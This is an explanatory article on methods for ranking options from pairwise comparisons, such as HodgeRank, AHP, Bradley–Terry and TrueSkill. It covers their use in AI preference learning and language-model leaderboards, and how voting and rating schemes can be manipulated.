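HodgeRank adjusts for the strength of opponents because each option's score is the opponent's score plus the margin, averaged over the option's comparisons. B's three comparisons give 3 − 1, 1 + 1 and 0 + 2, so B's score is 2. When every pair has been compared equally often, the scores match the positions on Saari's line, and HodgeRank gives the Borda order.

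The scores are unique, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero, only if the comparisons link all the options. If A and B had been compared only with each other, and C and D only with each other, we could add 100 points to both A and B without changing the fit, so we could not tell from the data whether A is better than C.

### What the leftover margins measure

Real margins rarely fit so well. Suppose D now meets A and wins by 1. The best-fitting scores become 1 for B, ½ for both A and C, and 0 for D. The squares of the five margins add up to 8, and the fitted differences account for 2. The other 6 belongs to the cyclic part, so three quarters of the variation doesn't fit any ranking. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking should always come with such a measure of its reliability. They say the cyclic part may be a real feature of the judges' preferences, whereas Saari assumes it is an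 error.

The cyclic part also has two components. *Local* inconsistency comes from triples of options, such as A, B and D in the example. *Global* inconsistency appears only in longer loops, and only when some pairs are missing. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A is never compared with C, nor B with D. No three options have all been compared with each other, but the loop of four is still inconsistent.

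If the inconsistency is mostly local, the order of neighbouring options is doubtful but the broad order may be sound. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Large global inconsistency makes even the broad order doubtful.

Pooling many judges can fill most of the gaps. In a set of film ratings released by Netflix, 99 per cent of the possible ratings are missing, but only 0.22 per cent of the pairs of films had no viewer who rated both. The weights wᵢⱼ matter a great deal in such data, since far more people will have compared two blockbusters than two obscure films. Pooling assumes that the people who compared one pair have similar tastes to those who compared another.

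### Filling the gaps in an AHP matrix

The geometric mean method extends to incomplete matrices in the same way as the Borda count. It fits the weights to the logarithms of only the judgements that were made. Csató and Bozóki describe its use on the 2010 Chess Olympiad, where 149 teams played 11 rounds and only 810 of the 11,026 possible pairs met.

There are two ways to extend the eigenvector method to missing comparisons. One fills the empty cells with the numbers that make the largest eigenvalue, and therefore the inconsistency, as small as possible. If A is 3 times as good as B and B is twice as good as C, it fills in 6 for A over C. The other, from Harker, puts a zero in each empty cell and adds 1 to the row's diagonal entry for each empty cell. This is the same as assuming that the missing ratio equals the ratio of the final weights, because wᵢ/wⱼ times wⱼ is wᵢ, which is also what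 the extra 1 on the diagonal contributes.

Least squares and the smallest-eigenvalue method always fill in missing comparisons with the same values when there are four options or fewer. They can differ when there are five, though the difference may be small. In one example with a single missing comparison, they fill in 0.171 and 0.180.

Filling the gaps to reduce inconsistency makes the judge look more consistent than they are. With six options and all 15 judgements, random answers have an average consistency index of 1.25. If nine of the judgements are missing, the average is 0.16, so the usual consistency ratio would understate the inconsistency almost eightfold. Csató and Bozóki recommend dividing the consistency index by the average index for random matrices with the same number of gaps. In their example, a person compares six summer houses, and the unadjusted ratio stays below 0.1 throughout.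 The adjusted ratio jumps after the seventh answer, early enough for the person to reconsider it.

Least squares has a worse problem when the judge says only which option is better. Csató and Bozóki give an example with seven options, 11 comparisons and no cycles, where every win is recorded as the same fixed ratio. Option 1 beats option 2 but receives a lower weight. Option 1's other two wins are over the two weakest options, and least squares pulls its weight down towards the fixed ratio to theirs, so option 1 would have scored higher without those two wins.

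Another way of filling the gaps avoids this. It first minimises the inconsistency of the worst triple of options, then of the second worst, and so on. If the judge's answers contain no cycle, the resulting weights do not contradict any of them.

The best–worst method can also wrongly give another option more weight than the one the judge named as best. But with six options, least squares contradicts the judge's choice of best or worst in only 56 of the 134 million possible sets of answers on Saaty's scale.

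### How rating models adjust for opponents

A Bradley–Terry fit matches expected wins to actual wins, so it accounts for each player's opponents. Suppose A plays only B and wins 6 games out of 10. B also wins 8 out of 10 against C and 9 out of 10 against D. B has won 70 per cent of its games and A only 60 per cent, but 20 of B's games were against weak opponents, and the fit rates A 1.5 times as strong as B. Unlike in the case of option 1 above, a win can't count against the winner in this model.

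Bradley–Terry can fail even when comparisons link all the options. If one group of players has won every game against the rest, the group's estimated advantage grows towards infinity. Newman solves this by assuming in advance that a player's chance of beating an average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving every player one win and one loss against an imaginary average opponent.

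TrueSkill always produces a rating because it starts every player at the same mean skill. It can rank players from two leagues that have never met, but the comparison between leagues depends on their newcomers being equally good on average. If one league is full of professionals, that comparison will be wrong however many games they play against each other.

### When is counting wins enough?

These adjustments matter less when all pairs are compared about equally often. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) studies data in which the number of times each pair is compared is random, with the same odds for every pair. The task is to find the k options with the highest true scores, where an option's true score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

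Let c be the average number of comparisons per pair. Counting wins finds the right k options almost every time if the gap in true score between the last option that belongs in the top k and the next one is at least

8 √(ln n / (n c)).

The chance of an error is then at most 1/n¹⁴. If the gap can be as small as one seventh of the square root, every method has at least a one-in-seven chance of failing in the worst case. So no method can improve on counting wins, apart from the constants 8 and 1/7.

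But the constants in the two bounds are far apart. For 100 options and a gap of 5 percentage points, the guarantee requires about 1,180 comparisons of each pair, while the impossibility result only rules out reliable success with fewer than about 0.4 comparisons per pair. The theorem shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but it isn't much help in planning a survey.

Shah and Wainwright also ran simulations with 500 options. Ranking options by their number of wins always found the top 125 in the five kinds of data that met their condition, including one that mixed two groups of judges with opposite preferences. A method based on the Bradley–Terry model often failed when the data didn't fit that model. On real data from online workers, who compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in texts, counting wins also led to fewer errors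 than the Bradley–Terry method.

This is good evidence for counting wins when the schedule is random, but the test favours that method because it defines the "right" order by average chance of winning, which is what a Borda count estimates. A supporter of Condorcet would not accept this definition when it disagrees with the pairwise majorities.

*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) shows that HodgeRank approaches the best possible ranking as random comparisons accumulate, if the Bradley–Terry model is true. A version of the Borda count and a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit both do so under a weaker "low-noise" condition. Roughly, the condition is that if A usually beats B, A also has a higher average chance than B of beating the other items.

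They call the result for Bradley–Terry surprising because the fit can give the right order even when its model is wrong. The result makes sense because, with balanced comparisons, the fit ranks options by their total wins. The condition also explains much of the result, since it rules out cases where Borda and the majorities disagree.

If pairs are chosen at random and there are few comparisons, some options may never be compared with anything. With 100 options and about 114 randomly chosen pairs, roughly ten options will be left out, and no method can rank those.

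### Choosing the next pair

We can use the answers so far to choose the next question, instead of fixing the schedule in advance. Herbrich and colleagues roughly estimate how many games TrueSkill needs when it arranges the matches. Describing a player's place among n players takes about log₂ n bits of information. An eight-player game supplies up to log₂ 8, or 3, bits per player, so they estimate that about five games each should be enough for the players in the Halo 2 trial, though two of the highest-rated players took about ten.

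The result is encouraging, but it comes from only two players. The theoretical limit is also too low. Eight players can finish in 40,320 orders, so a game can provide at most 15.3 bits, not 24, and the corrected limit is about eight games.

The goals of arranging even matches and finding informative ones are only partly aligned, although Herbrich and colleagues say they are aligned because both favour unpredictable results. A game between two established players with equal ratings is unpredictable, but if σ is 1 for both, it reduces the variance of each player's rating by less than 2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a game between two newcomers. TrueSkill still rates the established pair as a much better match, even though their game is less informative.

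Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, directly measure how much information each comparison is expected to give. Their method, ASAP, uses a model much like TrueSkill's. For each pair it considers, it calculates how much the estimated scores of all the options, and the uncertainty in them, would change if the first option won and if the second did. It averages the two changes, weighted by the probability of each result, and picks the pair with the largest average. To save time, it mostly skips pairs whose result is obvious.

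ASAP can also choose a batch of n − 1 pairs that links all the options, so none is left out and several judges can work at once. The researchers tested ASAP in simulations with 20 options and on real judgements of image and video quality. They report that it estimated scores more accurately than existing methods, including TrueSkill's matchmaking, a sorting method and the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar results so far.

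In *GitRanking*, Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022) used ASAP with TrueSkill to rank 301 software topics from general to specific. Comparing every pair once would have taken 45,150 judgements. They found that placing a new topic on the finished list takes about 15 comparisons. With perfect answers, repeatedly comparing the new topic with the middle of the remaining list would take at most nine.

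Known features of the options can reduce the work further. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist ordering X-rays by disease severity. The method learns how an image's contents relate to its score, so each answer also provides evidence about similar images, including ones nobody has compared yet. It asks about pairs whose answer is hard to predict *and* about which the model is still uncertain, which avoids the problem with TrueSkill's established equals. In tests that included three sets of human judgements, it needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives.

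A simpler approach for questionnaires that people may abandon halfway is to ask the questions in a fixed order. Csató and Bozóki describe research that found good orders for up to six options. Wherever the person stops, the pairs compared so far are usually the set that, among all sets with the same number of pairs, gives weights closest on average to those from a full matrix.

### A test of methods and schedules together

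Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several combinations of schedule and scoring method. They simulated 100 options with normally distributed true values, made ties more likely between options of similar value, and measured the correlation between estimated and true values.

Comparing all 4,950 pairs once gave a correlation of about 0.96 with either Borda or Elo scores. The other methods used about 550 comparisons. With random pairs, Bradley–Terry did better than Borda and Elo. Only full Swiss tournaments consistently beat Bradley–Terry with random pairs. The best was the researchers' own version, Swiss InfoGain, which chooses the pairs whose results are hardest to predict. They report that it did even better than comparing all the pairs.

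They also tried budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, running 100 simulations for each. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Borda count of all pairs, repeated several times, needed more than 15,000 to clearly overtake it. Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do the same, and 20,000 to match the Borda count.

The last comparison is weak evidence about Borda and Bradley–Terry as scoring methods, because Borda had a balanced schedule and Bradley–Terry had random pairs. On the same balanced data, a full Bradley–Terry fit would have ranked the options exactly as Borda did. The fit used in the experiment may also have been incomplete, since the published procedure stops after 20 small steps. The Swiss InfoGain result needs checking too, because the reported number of comparisons differs between the two experiments, and the published procedure,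 followed literally, would compare every pair in every round.

The advantage of Swiss pairing over random pairing when there are few comparisons is more believable, since it agrees with the reasoning behind ASAP. But Swiss pairing makes raw wins unsuitable for ranking. Strong options mostly meet other strong options, so the schedule becomes more uneven as results accumulate, and the scores have to account for which opponents each option faced.

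## What does a single ranking report when the judges disagree?

More comparisons reduce the errors that come from chance, but they can't remove a real disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 judges choose A over B. In a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, A has a slightly higher score and the other 40 judges chose B by chance, so a different 40 might choose B if everyone answered again. But the same 60–40 tally could also come from 60 judges who would always choose A and 40 who would always choose B, because they want different things.

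If judges keep splitting evenly between A and B, TrueSkill gives them similar means and their σ values shrink, because σ measures uncertainty about an option's score, not disagreement about its merits. AHP can also hide a split. If one judge says that A is 9 times as good as B and another says the opposite, the geometric mean of their answers is 1, the same as if both had called the options equal.

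### A Borda count of a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when judges disagree and the data don't record who made each judgement, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, which is the average share of judges who prefer an option to each of the others. They assume that each judge has their own utility for every option and picks whichever of two options has the higher one.

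As with balanced comparisons in general, the fit gives the Borda order because it matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. This holds even when the votes don't come from a Bradley–Terry model and the model is completely wrong about how the judges vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

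The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the tallies match the population's true shares. It also assumes that every option can have any score. The second assumption often fails when researchers train language models on human preferences, because they fit a formula that calculates an answer's score from its features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a formula can rank one answer below another even if every judge prefers it. For example, if the formula uses only length and judges usually prefer longer answers, it will favour the longer answer even in a pair where everybody prefers the shorter one.

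Finally, the theorem assumes that judges compare all pairs equally often. In Saari's 33-voter profile, a model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons per pair ranks X first, although Y beats X by 17 to 16. If judges compare X with Y more than seven times as often as they compare either with Z, the model ranks Y first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

If the organisers draw both options in each pair independently from the same distribution, the fit ranks options by their average success against an opponent from that distribution, which is how *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines the Borda count. For other schedules, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real vote shares, with each pair weighted by how often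 judges compared it, so the ranking depends partly on the schedule.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between answers from two unnamed language models, corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs of models that come up often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the site's ranking as effectively a Borda count.

### Neither a majority verdict nor average welfare

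The 33-voter profile shows that a fitted score isn't a majority verdict. The score doesn't generally measure people's average benefit either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth +20 to each of the others. Showing the information is worth +3.2 per user on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

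If judges sometimes answer by chance, the tallies contain some information about strength of feeling, because people with strong preferences answer more reliably. But this information isn't enough to ensure that the option with the higher average score wins. Suppose a quarter of judges prefer A by 4 units and the rest prefer B by 1 unit, and each judge's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with these differences in score. The first group chooses A 98 per cent of the time and the second group chooses A 27 per cent of the time. B wins with 55 per cent of the votes, although A is better by 0.25 units on average. The tallies don't fully reflect the first group's stronger preference, because a judge can't choose A more than 100 per cent of the time.

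Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from such data. They also prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can get this order wrong even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. This would happen in the 33-voter profile if the 17 voters who prefer Y to X felt strongly about it and the other 16 hardly cared.

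According to their theory, the fit gets the order right if individual tastes vary around each option's average independently and in the same way for every option, as they would with normally distributed noise. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a minority cares far more about one option than anyone cares about the alternative.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much welfare a group could lose by comparing the best possible average utility with what a voting rule achieves in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. With β = 5, someone choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Even then, if each person answers only one question, for every rule there is some population where it achieves no more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average.

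For large β, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. A rule called maximal lotteries comes as close to the limit as any rule can. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks a winner at random, with probabilities that no rival can beat on average. This gives Condorcet's supporters a welfare argument about the worst case, but it doesn't show that the Borda count does worse in a typical election.

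Asking the same people more than once would help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, people who answer twice will contradict themselves half the time, whereas if they are divided into two committed camps, they almost never will. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repeats it takes to rank options by average utility. With the best methods, making the smallest gap in average utility ten times narrower adds only a fixed number of repeats per person. With the most obvious method, which estimates each person's preferences within fixed limits and averages the estimates, the same change multiplies the number of repeats by at least about 100.

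These results assume that people answer afresh each time, but they may remember their earlier answers. Repeated judgements from the same person are also scarce. An early set of Chatbot Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

AHP avoids some of this difficulty by asking judges directly how strongly they prefer one option to another. If three judges say that B is twice as good as A and one says that A is 9 times as good as B, the geometric mean of their judgements puts A slightly ahead, by a ratio of 1.03. But this is fair to the majority only if "9 times" means the same to all four judges.

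### What pairwise tallies lose

If half of a group ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half ranks them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Any method that uses only the pairwise tallies and treats the options alike must declare a three-way tie in both cases.

But the obvious compromise is b in the first group and a in the second. If people value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 8 and their last choice at 0, the compromise is worth 8 on average and each of the other options is worth 5. The Borda count misses this compromise, despite its reputation for finding them, because a first place and a last place earn the same points as two second places.

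*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations whose users disagree in different ways about six language models but produce the same leaderboard. In the first, 60 per cent of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, all with f in fourth place. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every contest by 60 to 40, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f.

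If each user tries the top three models, a, b and c, everyone in the population with ten groups will try their favourite, but 40 per cent of users in the population with two camps will try the three models they like least.

*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) proposes explaining a table of tallies as a mixture of several rankings, such as one held by 90 per cent of people and another by 10 per cent. This could reveal a minority, but the six-model example shows that very different mixtures can produce the same table. Choosing between them requires a further assumption or data about individuals.

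### Does one score per model fit the Arena votes?

If each language model has one Bradley–Terry score, the odds that model A beats model C must equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this rule on votes from Chatbot Arena and found departures too large for sampling noise to explain. Tang, Wang and Jin had also rejected the Bradley–Terry model on votes about language models.

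Xing suggests that judges pay limited attention. A close vote may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw most judges missed. However, mixing voters with different tastes, or different kinds of requests, could also break the multiplication rule.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested a more specific prediction about near-copies: votes between related models should be more lopsided than their scores imply. Suppose half of all voters like chatty answers and half prefer terse ones. When two versions of the same chatty language model are compared, their shared style can't decide the vote, so even a small improvement may win most of the votes. When either version is compared with a terse rival, many votes depend on taste in style, which pulls the result towards 50–50.

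In Thurstone's terms, a judge's impressions of two related options tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference falls from √2σ to √(2(1 − ρ))σ, so the option with the higher score wins more often than if the impressions were uncorrelated.

Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million votes on 129 language models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they classified every pair of models by how closely the two were related. They then estimated a multiplier for the log-odds between related models, relative to those between unrelated models. If one score per model were enough, the multiplier would be 1. They repeated the test on about 136,000 votes on newer models from 2025.

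| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

Multiplying the odds of winning by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent. The larger Llama 3 model, for example, won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

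The effect persisted when the researchers restricted the test to English, removed duplicate requests or let scores change from week to week. Its size depends partly on how ties are counted. The researchers left ties out of the main analysis, and counting each one as half a win reduces the 2023–24 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The 2025 multipliers are jointly different from 1, but each is uncertain because the data set is smaller.

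This is good evidence that one score per model gives the wrong odds between related models. It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from differences in taste between voters. Even a single voter might find it easier to compare two similar answers, and Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They point out that limited attention alone should have the opposite effect, because near-copies should be harder to tell apart.

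Correcting the scores for family relationships between models barely changed the leaderboard. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no model moved by more than 8 Elo points. About 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models, and these largely determine the order. Ignoring family relationships matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, however many the researchers added.

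### Separate rankings, or one that represents everybody

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about disagreement on the same website. The researchers analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 language models and fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings by language, language family and type of task. Scores were much further apart in the single-language rankings than in the overall ranking. Grok-4, one of the overall top five, came last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

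They then looked for a small set of rankings that would cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings together covered more than 96 per cent of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21 per cent at the same threshold.

This comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because a vote counts as covered if *any* of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, even if everyone had voted by tossing a coin. The researchers also tested the rankings on the votes they had used to fit them, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models reliably.

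Moondra and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair. A single score per model can easily produce this result, since it would happen if every pair split 64 to 36. The better evidence is that random groups of votes showed much less spread than language groups. Language models plausibly differ in quality between languages, and a user who knows which language they need would benefit from a separate ranking.

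Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but require it to have *local stability*: for every k, and for each option outside the top k, at most a fraction 1/k of users may prefer that option to *all* of the top k. In their population with two opposing camps, the ranking from a to f fails at k = 3, because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, and the limit is a third. Moving f up to third place fixes this. The condition does not restrict which option comes first, since at k = 1 the limit is 100 per cent. It is designed for shortlists from which people will try several options.

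Their method builds a shortlist in rounds, each time searching for options that suit the people whom earlier choices served badly. Each user's next question has to depend on their previous answers. The number of questions per user grows roughly in proportion to the length of the shortlist, and few Arena users have answered that many.

The method guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied users stays below about 16/k for a shortlist, or 64/k for a full ranking. For a top five, both limits are above 100 per cent, so the guarantee is of no use for lists that short.

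The case for the method therefore rests on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading language models and the 20 largest categories of request on Chatbot Arena, and simulated users whose rankings varied around the Bradley–Terry ranking for their category. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five. With more variation, it violated local stability only for the top five, and with a lot of variation, it never did. Two versions of the new method satisfied local stability every time. So a standard leaderboard can leave out a sizeable group, but we can't tell from simulated users how many real users it leaves out.

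Another possibility is to publish a measure of disagreement with each score. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a model like Thurstone's in which every option has its own spread as well as its own mean. The spread describes the variation between judgements, so unlike TrueSkill's σ, it doesn't shrink towards zero as data accumulate. They tested the method on comparisons in which some judges had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The scores explained 89 per cent of the estimated variation in utility for the helpfulness judgements alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 53 per cent when the two sets were mixed and the instructions hidden. The method had therefore detected that the mixed judgements followed different standards.

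### In defence of one score

A single score is easy to understand and needs little data. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, methods that gave each language model several extra numbers barely improved the predictions overall, and they did worse on pairs missing from the data used to fit them. Richer methods also did no better on most of Tang, Wang and Jin's data.

Maskin also argues for the Borda count on the grounds that it takes some account of how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Average welfare is not always a better goal, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

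Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as an option with broad support, which few people strongly oppose. They also report the standard criticism that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The seriousness of this criticism depends on whether people have to share the result. A town that can build only one library has a good reason to choose a design that nearly everyone can accept. People choosing a language model can each use a different one, so they gain much less from a compromise.

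## How can each method be manipulated?

The examples so far assume that voters and judges answer honestly and that players try to win. Anyone who cares about the result may have a reason to answer dishonestly or lose on purpose.

### Ranking a rival falsely low

Suppose 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 160 points to 140. The 40 voters can make B win by pretending that A is the worst of the three.

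| Voters | Ballot | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40, honest | B, A, C | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| 40, strategic | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |

With the strategic ballots, B wins by 140 to 120. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. Only 21 of the 40 voters need to use it, since each false ballot takes one point from A, whose lead was 20. A is safe from burying only if more than two thirds of the voters support A.

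Maskin's defence of the Borda count relies on ballots for evidence of a wide gap between two options, and the 40 voters faked that evidence by putting C between B and A. In a majority vote between A and B, they would gain nothing by lying, and A would win by 60 to 40.

A's supporters can retaliate by ranking B last, which puts A back in front. But when there are more options, burying on both sides can elect an option that every voter likes less than A or B. With a fourth option, D, that everyone likes least, honest votes give A 260 points, B 240, C 100 and D none. If A's 60 supporters instead vote A, C, D, B and B's 40 supporters vote B, C, D, A, C wins with 200 points to A's 180.

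### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for picking a single winner from voters' rankings can be manipulated if at least three options can win and no one voter always decides the result. Under any such rule, for some combination of preferences, a single voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. The Borda count is then the same as majority voting, and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Maskin adds that asking voters to rate numerically how strongly they prefer each option would make the problem worse, because they could gain by exaggerating even with two options.

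The theorem shows that a false ballot sometimes helps the voter who casts it, but not how often it helps or whether the voter could tell when it would. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied both questions for single voters in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated committees of 5 to 21 people with 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count even when they were given only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. Adding the sizes of the majorities made a substantial difference only against the Borda count and Black's rule, which uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner.

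Instant-runoff voting was much harder to manipulate with limited information, although a voter who knew every other ballot could often gain by voting dishonestly. Two methods that always elect a Condorcet winner were the least manipulable of the eight. A false ballot can still create a cycle under such methods, but the networks rarely found a way to benefit from this. Borda seems to have known that his method could be manipulated. Holliday and colleagues quote his remark that it was "intended for only honest men".

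Groups of voters have more power to manipulate a result than individuals do. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, counts a profile (a set of ballots) as manipulable if some group could change its ballots to elect a candidate whom all its members prefer. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in less than 12 per cent of profiles based on Netflix film ratings, whether there were 3 candidates or 11. The Borda count was about as manipulable as Black's rule with three candidates, but became more manipulable as the number of candidates grew. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, which use Borda scores only to eliminate candidates, were less manipulable than both.

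In profiles from real political elections, manipulation was possible much less often, but the rules came in a similar order. Durand's explanation is that most elections have one candidate who is stronger than the rest, and a rule becomes safe from manipulation once that candidate's lead is large enough, with the necessary lead depending on the rule. These rates measure how often manipulation is possible, not how often it happens, since they assume that the group knows how everyone else will vote and can coordinate perfectly.

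*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) presents simple algorithms that found the best false ballots for a group of voters in many Borda elections. This suggests that working out how to manipulate a Borda count may not be too difficult in practice.

Saari disagrees with the general view, claiming in 1994 that the Borda count minimises the likelihood that a small group can manipulate the result (quoted in Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas*, 2002). This is compatible with Durand's findings, which cover groups of any size. It is harder to reconcile with those of Holliday and colleagues, who studied the smallest possible group, a single voter, and still found the Borda count highly manipulable.

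### Kiribati and Nauru

Reilly's article describes two Pacific island states that have used the Borda count or a version of it. In Kiribati, the public elected the president from a shortlist of members of parliament. If more than three members wanted to stand, parliament chose four of them by a Borda count, in which each member gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four names.

In 1991 Kiribati's popular first president couldn't run again, and four political groups each put forward two names. The government and a group of independents called the Waaki ae Boou agreed to vote together to keep the leaders of the other two groups off the shortlist. Reilly takes the figures from a study by Howard Van Trease.

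| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
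| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Tito, the leader of the opposition, received ten first-place votes but finished behind two candidates who had none. The totals suggest that most of the allied members ranked their own main candidate first, the two minor allied candidates second and third, and their ally's main candidate fourth, leaving no points for Tito or Tentoa. The two minor candidates then went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Together they won less than 10 per cent of the public vote, and Teannaki became president.

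The alliance's two main candidates had 28 of the 41 first places, and a majority that large would get its way under many rules. But it could not have excluded Tito if each member had cast one vote and the top four had gone through. Tito would have had ten votes, and 28 members could not have given four other candidates more than ten votes each.

Nauru has elected its parliament with a modified Borda count since 1971. A first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on. Nauruans call it the Dowdall system, after Desmond Dowdall, the secretary for justice who persuaded the cabinet to adopt it.

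These weights make burying less effective. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, A would win an honest vote by 80 points to 70, and would still win by 73 to 70 if the 40 ranked A last. Each false ballot takes only a sixth of a point from A, while each first place adds a whole point. A needs about 57 per cent of the voters to be safe from burying, instead of the two thirds needed in an ordinary Borda count. The totals are the same if the 40 voters rank a near-copy of B second, so the clone that changes the winner of an ordinary Borda count would fail here too.

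Reilly found no evidence that strategic voting had done serious damage in Nauru, but added that there was "precious little evidence for its absence, either". He thinks Kiribati was different because a few dozen politicians can agree on a plan, while voters in a general election would need far more information and coordination. But most of Nauru's districts have only a few hundred voters, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds.

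### One extreme judge in group AHP

A Borda voter can widen the gap between two options only by placing others between them, but an AHP judge can do it by stating a more extreme ratio. Suppose three judges compare A with B, and the group takes the geometric mean of their answers. If two say A is twice as good as B and the third says it is half as good, the answers 2, 2 and 1/2 average to 1.26, which favours A. If the third judge says 1/9 instead, the average falls to 0.76, which favours B.

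An answer of 1/9 outweighs even three answers of 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 is only 8. The median would be 2 in both three-judge cases, so the extreme answer would make no difference. But the median answers of several perfectly consistent judges can be inconsistent with each other.

*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller example with four options. Six experts all put option 1 first, and their combined priorities are 0.369 for option 1 and 0.307 for option 2. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts lobbying for option 2, which now leads by 0.335 to 0.266.

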